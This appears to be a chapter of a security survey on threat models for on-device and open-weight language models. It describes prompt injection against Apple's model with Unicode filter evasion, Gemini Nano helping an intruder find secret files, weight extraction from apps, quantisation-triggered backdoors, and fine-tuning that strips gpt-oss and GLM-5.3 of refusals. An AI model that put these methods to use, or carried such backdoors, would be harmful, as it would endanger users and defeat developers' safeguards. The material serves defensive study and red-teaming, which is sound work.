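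A thief has little use for a model that comes with every new phone, and whether the device is locked mainly determines what they can get from it. A repairer often has the passcode and an hour alone with the device, and can install a program that keeps working after the owner gets the device back. None of the tests of Apple's and Google's models described here included a thief or a repairer, so the last row of the table is based on general knowledge of device security.

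Another review titled *SoK*, published in July 2026, covers AI on phones and sorts attackers by whether they target the model's input, its stored file or the running program. These categories help in choosing techniques, but they don't separate attackers by motive, since an owner and a repairer can both attack the stored file for different reasons.

### Testing Apple's model with planted text

RSAC tested whether text on a web page or in an email could take control of an app that uses Apple's model. The attack had to make the model follow the planted instruction and get past both filters.

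For the first part, the researchers used an optimisation program to find strings of text that make a model obey any instruction placed between them. For the second, they used a feature of Unicode, the standard for digital text, to write forbidden words in a form that looked normal on screen but that the filters did not detect.

The researchers built 100 prompts, each from a randomly chosen task, a passage of Wikipedia and an offensive sentence that the model was supposed to output. The attack worked on 76% of them. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

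The test measured control over what the model writes, not theft. The harm in practice depends on what data and functions an app gives the model. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* estimated that between 100,000 and one million people were using vulnerable apps.

The researchers told Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, more than five months later. Phones without the update remain vulnerable.

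*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes Apple's own human and automated safety evaluations of the model and of each feature that uses it, and lists prompt injection among the known risks.

### Gemini Nano as a burglar's assistant

Fleshman and Lucas studied an intruder whose program already runs on a laptop with the user's permissions, perhaps after a phishing email. The program can read the user's files without a model, so they asked whether Gemini Nano could help it find the valuable ones.

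The model found 93% of the files that contained passwords, keys or similar secrets. In a set of 500 files, half of them realistic decoys, 65% of the files it flagged contained secrets. When ordinary program files replaced the decoys, that share rose to 90%.

Even the second figure overstates how well the model would work on a real laptop, where few files contain secrets. If half the files in that test also contained secrets, the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. On a laptop with 10,000 files, ten of them with secrets, it would flag about nine correctly and a thousand wrongly. The intruder would still avoid reading about 9,000 files, but an ordinary search for words like "password" might work as well, and Fleshman and Lucas don't compare the two.

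They then gave the model a longer task. It had to read a password from a computer-generated webcam picture of a sticky note, open an encrypted archive, find a secret key in one of five files, and copy that file to a folder. When they told it only to recover any credentials, it succeeded in 60% of trials. When they gave it a numbered plan and a checklist, it succeeded in 82% (41 of 50). It copied the wrong file in two of the nine failures and ran out of steps in the other seven.

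An intruder who uses a hosted model needs an API key, which the provider can revoke, and creates network traffic that a company can notice. In this case, the program needed no key and created no traffic while the model worked. Windows Defender did not flag the version the researchers used for this job, though it did flag a larger version that could take screenshots and move the mouse.

Chrome requires a click from the user before first downloading the model, but the researchers' program could fake the click. Google marked their report "Won't Fix" because Chrome's security rules exclude attackers who can already run programs as the user. The rule is defensible for a browser, since such an attacker can do far worse things, but it leaves whoever manages the computer to decide whether to block the model. Two of Chrome's settings for organisations block it completely, along with the legitimate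 features that depend on it.

### Copying models out of apps

Many apps include their own models. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) studied 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Most of these models did narrow jobs, such as recognising faces or reading bank cards.

To measure protection, the researchers unpacked each app, looked for model files, and calculated how random their contents were. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a file's bytes that have the value *i*, the file's entropy is

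*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A file's entropy reaches its maximum of 8 bits per byte when all 256 possible byte values are equally common, as they nearly are in an encrypted file. Unencrypted models usually scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers excluded compressed files, which also look random, and counted any remaining file above 7.99 as encrypted.

By this measure, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) did not protect their models at all. Encryption often failed too, because a phone has to decrypt a model before running it. The researchers ran apps with encrypted models on a phone they controlled, searched its memory, and extracted models from 66% of the apps, apparently counting only those they ran. The 18 different models they obtained also appeared in other apps, 347 in all, because developers often license the same model from one supplier.

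Later surveys found much the same. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that researchers studying more than 200,000 Android apps extracted 16,500 models, but that methods based on memory and side channels that worked in the laboratory often failed on real apps. Another tool, DeMistify, avoided much of this difficulty by using the app's own code to run the model, and could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

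Apple's small models are no better hidden. Agyemang and colleagues found readable parameters in 368 of 1,137 model files. They took many of the files from operating-system images that anyone can download, so an attacker doesn't need a phone to get those.

A stolen model also helps an attacker target other people's devices, because those devices run identical copies. When the researchers put invisible characters into 20 text messages, one of Apple's message filters classified 13 of them differently, and the results were the same on all three copies tested.

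*TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes running language models inside TrustZone, a protected area of many phone processors, so that the main operating system cannot read the decrypted weights. Similar protection on servers has failed against people with physical access, which every phone's owner has.

### A model that misbehaves only after compression

Developers usually round a model's weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4, before putting it on a small device. This step, called quantisation, shrinks a model with three billion weights from 6 GB to 1.5 GB. People tend to assume the rounded model is as safe as the original.

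*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that this assumption can fail. Many different weights round to the same value, so an attacker can choose among them.

Suppose a toy model has two weights and misbehaves whenever they add up to more than 1.5. The device rounds each weight to the nearest whole number:

| | Weights | Sum | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's first version | 1.1 and 0.9 | 2.0 | Misbehaves |
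| The version the attacker publishes | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | Behaves |
| The published version after rounding | 1 and 1 | 2 | Misbehaves |

Any weight between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds to 1. The attacker can therefore adjust both weights within that range until the full-precision model shows no harmful behavior, and rounding will bring that behavior back. A reviewer who tests the published full-precision model finds nothing wrong.

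Real models have billions of weights, which gives the attacker far more room. In 2025, Egashira, Staab and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, extended the attack to the more complicated rounding used in GGUF, a popular file format for running models with programs such as Ollama. These are some results from the two papers:

| What the researchers measured | Model | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, rounded |
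|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | Gemma-2b | 0% | 0.13% | 74.7% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Successful jailbreaks | Llama 3.2-3B | 10.3% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Successful jailbreaks | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |

At full precision, the attacked StarCoder and Llama 3.2 models looked safer than the originals, which would make people more likely to choose them.

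Two studies from 2026 showed more serious consequences. In one, *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues attacked models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. After rounding, one model swapped friend and enemy in up to 85% of cases, compared with none before. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the attack easier to learn. How well the attack survived depended on the rounding method, so an insider who knows the victim's method has an advantage over an outsider who has to guess.

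In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan attacked models that use tools. At full precision, the models never took the planted action. After the kind of rounding most favourable to the attack, they took it in 76% to 100% of tests, but only when the input contained a trigger. Testing the rounded model is therefore necessary, but it may not reveal the behaviour, as with other backdoors.

One defence is to add small random numbers, or noise, to the weights before rounding. In the toy example, subtracting 0.2 from each published weight gives 0.4, which rounds to 0, so the model behaves normally. On the model Phi-2, Egashira and colleagues found that the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code after rounding from 18.5% to 97.5%. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's coding ability. The right amount differs between models, and the side effects are not well understood.

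This attacker never touches the device but must supply the model. Apple and Google develop their own models, so the risk is greater for a company that downloads an unknown developer's model and compresses it for its app.

### What local models gain and lose

Prompts that stay on the device never reach a provider's log, where an intruder or a curious employee could read them. This helps users who ask about private subjects such as health, but the benefit is smaller if the app keeps its own record of conversations or sends harder requests to a server.

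The developer cannot see misuse for the same reason. An attacker can try a jailbreak thousands of times on their own laptop without being flagged, and the developer has no account to ban. The developer also cannot be sure that old versions disappear. The public copy of Gemini Nano came from Chrome 128, while Fleshman and Lucas tested versions 156 and 157 in 2026.

The models' small size limits the harm. Gemini Nano planned poorly, often misjudged where buttons were on the screen, and in a standard test invented a tool call 25% of the time when no tool fitted the request. Someone who wants expert help with a weapon or a difficult hack would gain little by removing its refusals, and better models are available for download. For now, the owner's data is usually worth more to an attacker than the model. This could change as the models improve, because an intruder on a Chrome user's machine would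 benefit from the same improvements as the user.

A red team should test the three attackers separately. As the owner, it tries to copy the weights from storage and memory, then checks whether the device will load an altered file. As an app or web page, it starts without special permissions and plants text in documents that other apps will read. As a thief or repairer, it looks for saved prompts, starting with a locked device for the thief and an unlocked one for the repairer. The team should use the exact compressed files that users receive, on both the oldest version still in use and the newest.

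### Threat model: an owner, a malicious app and a thief

- Goal: the owner wants the weights or an altered model. The app or web page wants the owner's data. The thief or repairer wants that data too, or a lasting way into the device.
- Knowledge: all three can study an identical device of their own. A copied model lets them work out attacks in private.
- Access: the owner can often gain white-box and write access to their own copy. The app has black-box access plus whatever permissions it has obtained. The thief's access depends on the lock, and a repairer may have the passcode.
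- Resources: one device and plenty of time. Nobody limits or charges for queries.
- What the defender can see and undo: the developer sees almost nothing of how people use the model. It can publish an update, but it cannot force every device to install it or recall a copied file.

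## Anyone who downloads the weights: OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, whereas the owner of a phone may have to search its memory to get the weights of a model that runs on it. Anyone who downloads published weights has white-box access and can modify their own copy. To get the same access to a closed model, someone would have to hold a senior job at the developer or steal the weights.

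Anyone who downloads a model's weights becomes its operator and can run it without safeguard classifiers, use its gradients to compute jailbreaks, and train it further until it stops refusing. The developer can't see this happening or stop it by closing an account. The published version's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get from the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open models had nevertheless used refusals to estimate harm.

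Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make them. They took a nearly finished version of the larger of the two models and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

### An attacker with a million dollars

The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could give a finished one a lot of extra training. OpenAI used its own training system for the tests, which is probably better than what most attackers would have.

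OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. To remove the model's refusals, OpenAI rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a general science test.

They then trained it in each field. For biology, they taught it to do research with a web browser, answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

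To find out what gpt-oss would add to the models people could already download, OpenAI compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI also compared it with its own closed model o3, which it had rated below "High", its threshold for serious risk. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology comparison, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model.

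### What the training achieved

Testing the published version of a model can be very misleading. On one of the biology tests, a set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts' baseline.

| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
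| o3 | One point better on one of four tests, worse on the other three | No better on any test |
| The three open-weight models | Slightly better overall | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better on the long written questions, worse at finding mistakes in protocols | No human results, though a professional could probably solve most of the tasks |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

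Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably get much of the same benefit. Some attackers don't have to do any training, because many open models already have published versions that never refuse. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes this trend.

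In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and browsing helped only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 broke into any of the five simulated networks, which required attacks with several steps.

Repeated tries would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

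The researchers used simple tools and a fairly small set of training data with no real examples of unknown software flaws, so a better attacker might have got further. SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models, gave feedback on the work, but the paper does not record any objections they raised.

### The marginal-risk argument

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology with open models, but would not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The reasoning is a marginal-risk argument, in which a release is judged by how much danger it adds to what is already available.

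The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers gave the extra training to gpt-oss but not to the three rival open models. This makes the added risk look larger than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's case. The limits of the training data and tools weaken that case, because they may have hidden some of what gpt-oss could do.

A bigger problem is that small increases add up. If each new open model scores three points higher than the best one before it, ten releases raise the score by 30 points, and every developer can truthfully say that its model made little difference. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

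The worst case can also get worse after release. OpenAI used o3 to write some of the biology exercises, and an attacker can now use much stronger models to create training data for the same gpt-oss weights. The test estimated what a capable attacker could do in August 2025, but the weights will be available for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

### How the baseline moved in a year

Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that by September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

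GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, caused the most alarm. In the ExploitBench test, a model must turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a complete attack. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's results: GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is too small to show that either model is better.

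*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), also reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, far less than the budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker.

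Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits from alarm about open ones. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

There is some evidence on the other side. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in July, it failed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks. This was good evidence about open models in July, but GLM-5.3's results on the same benchmark have since made it out of date. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument in October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a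 serious attack to it. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and no provider has logs of a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, citing safety. According to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so the screening and monitoring don't cover copies that people run privately.

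Publishing gpt-oss now would add almost no cybersecurity risk. By the same argument, publishing a model slightly better than GLM-5.3 would seem to add little risk.

### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy, and the customer sends it prompts through the API. An attacker can try to remove refusals this way too, but the weights stay with the provider, which can inspect the examples, test the altered model before the customer uses it, keep its classifiers running, and close the account.

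Inspecting the fine-tuning examples is not enough to protect a model's safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on Wikipedia articles, and a safeguard that suppressed dangerous biological knowledge quickly stopped working. A provider checking those articles would have found nothing wrong, and an honest customer could disable the safeguard the same way by accident.

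Testing the altered model would catch that case, but it can miss hidden triggers like the ones Souly, Rando and colleagues planted through fine-tuning.

The classifiers and the ability to close accounts are then the main protection. If fine-tuning makes a model comply with 95% of forbidden requests and the classifiers stop 99% of the resulting answers, the attacker succeeds with about 1% of requests, compared with 95% for someone running the same altered model on their own computer.

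A red team testing such a service should upload one openly harmful set of examples, one harmless set, and one with a trigger. It should record which sets the provider rejects, how the refusal rate changes, and whether the provider closes the account. It should also check that the classifiers run on fine-tuned copies, since Anthropic's contractors spent months on a route where the classifiers did not run.

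### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can add safeguards after the main training, but O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. A likely reason is that these methods suppress knowledge without removing it, so a little training brings it back.

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model would resist tampering better if it had never learned the dangerous knowledge. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, a little over 8% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as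 harmless.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with fairly harmless questions on related biology. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered one, with no visible loss in unrelated subjects. To attack the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on scientific texts about the missing topics. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

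This is a big improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to get, and note that the data and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create. That expense could stop a hobbyist, but the attacker OpenAI imagined could afford it.

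An attacker can also get around the filter without training the model. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models did well, because the filter had removed facts but not the ability to read.

A second safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. Models with this safeguard resisted answering even with the passage in front of them. But fine-tuning weakens circuit breaking, and the passage then supplies the facts that the filter removed. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Testers should therefore give a filtered model relevant documents or a search tool, both before and after fine-tuning it.

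O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right documents may not need the model much. This is true when a single page clearly states the fact they need, but a model could still help a novice who has found twenty difficult papers and can't understand them.

OpenAI had also reduced the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but found no substantial effect when it compared the model with o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way. This is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' result. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half, and a model can presumably still learn a fact from half as many examples, whereas O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

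Filtering the training data would probably be less effective for a model like GLM-5.3. Filtering seems to work best for precise facts that appear in few documents, but breaking into software depends on the same knowledge as writing it, so removing that knowledge would also make the model worse at programming.

### Altered copies and dishonest developers

People who download a model can also be victims. In October 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, examined models whose developers publish the weights, the training data and the training software. They describe four adversaries:

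- someone who attacks the finished model through its inputs, with a jailbreak or planted text;
- an outsider who poisons public training data or redistributes altered weights;
- an insider at the developer;
- the developer itself, if it is dishonest.

The redistributor downloads a popular model, adds a hidden behaviour, and publishes the result under the original name on a website that looks genuine. Users can detect this by comparing the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the official one, because changing even one number in the weights produces a different hash. But many users never check. The official hash also doesn't help with a version that someone else has compressed or fine-tuned, because legitimate changes alter the hash too. The rounding used in compression can itself activate a planted behaviour.

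A hash gives no protection against a dishonest developer, because the harmful file is the official one. Publishing the training data and software helps less than it does for ordinary open-source software, where anyone can rebuild the program from its published code and check that the two match. Training a large model twice on the same data gives different weights, and few organisations could afford to try. A user therefore can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data, and a few poisoned documents are hard to find in such a large collection.

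A company that installs a security update protects itself, but honest users who install a safer version of a model don't protect the victims of attackers. Someone using a jailbroken model to attack others has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses. Zingg and colleagues conclude that developers must test a model before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

A red team working for an organisation that downloads models can post a harmlessly altered copy of one on an internal site and see whether staff check its hash before installing it.

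### The case for publishing weights

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, said in a 2024 report that open weights let less wealthy organisations take part in AI research and let people use models without sharing data with third parties.

Outsiders can also examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one. They can study its internal computations, look for backdoors and repeat a developer's safety tests. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could do this. Customers of a closed model have to trust that the provider is serving the model it advertises and that an update hasn't changed the model's behaviour.

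Nobody can take a downloaded model away, either. Vonk usually argues for local models for this reason, but admits that it also makes GLM-5.3 dangerous.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3's abilities too. People on both sides of the debate have a financial interest in it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants more open American models and sells the chips that run them, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei urges caution and sells access to closed models.

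The case for releasing a model's weights is strong when the model stays below a dangerous level of capability even after worst-case fine-tuning, as gpt-oss appeared to in 2025. The case is much weaker for the first open model to pass that level, because its developer can't recall the weights if a problem is discovered later. Developers currently set that level themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI policy, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release an advanced model.

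### Threat model: anyone who downloads the weights

- Goal: dangerous help that a hosted model would refuse, or a harmful copy that other people will install. A dishonest developer may want a hidden way to act against its own users.
- Knowledge: the architecture and weights, published methods for removing refusals, and sometimes the training data and software.
- Access: white-box and write access to a private copy, with no safeguards outside the weights. A customer of a fine-tuning service has grey-box access, and the provider's safeguards can stay in place.
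- Resources: from almost nothing, for someone who downloads a version that never refuses, to more than a million dollars for specialised training. Good training data may cost more than the computing time.
- What the defender can see and undo: the developer can test the worst case before release and delay or cancel the release. Afterwards it cannot see how people use private copies, and it cannot recall or repair them. A provider of fine-tuning can inspect the data, delete the altered model and close the account.
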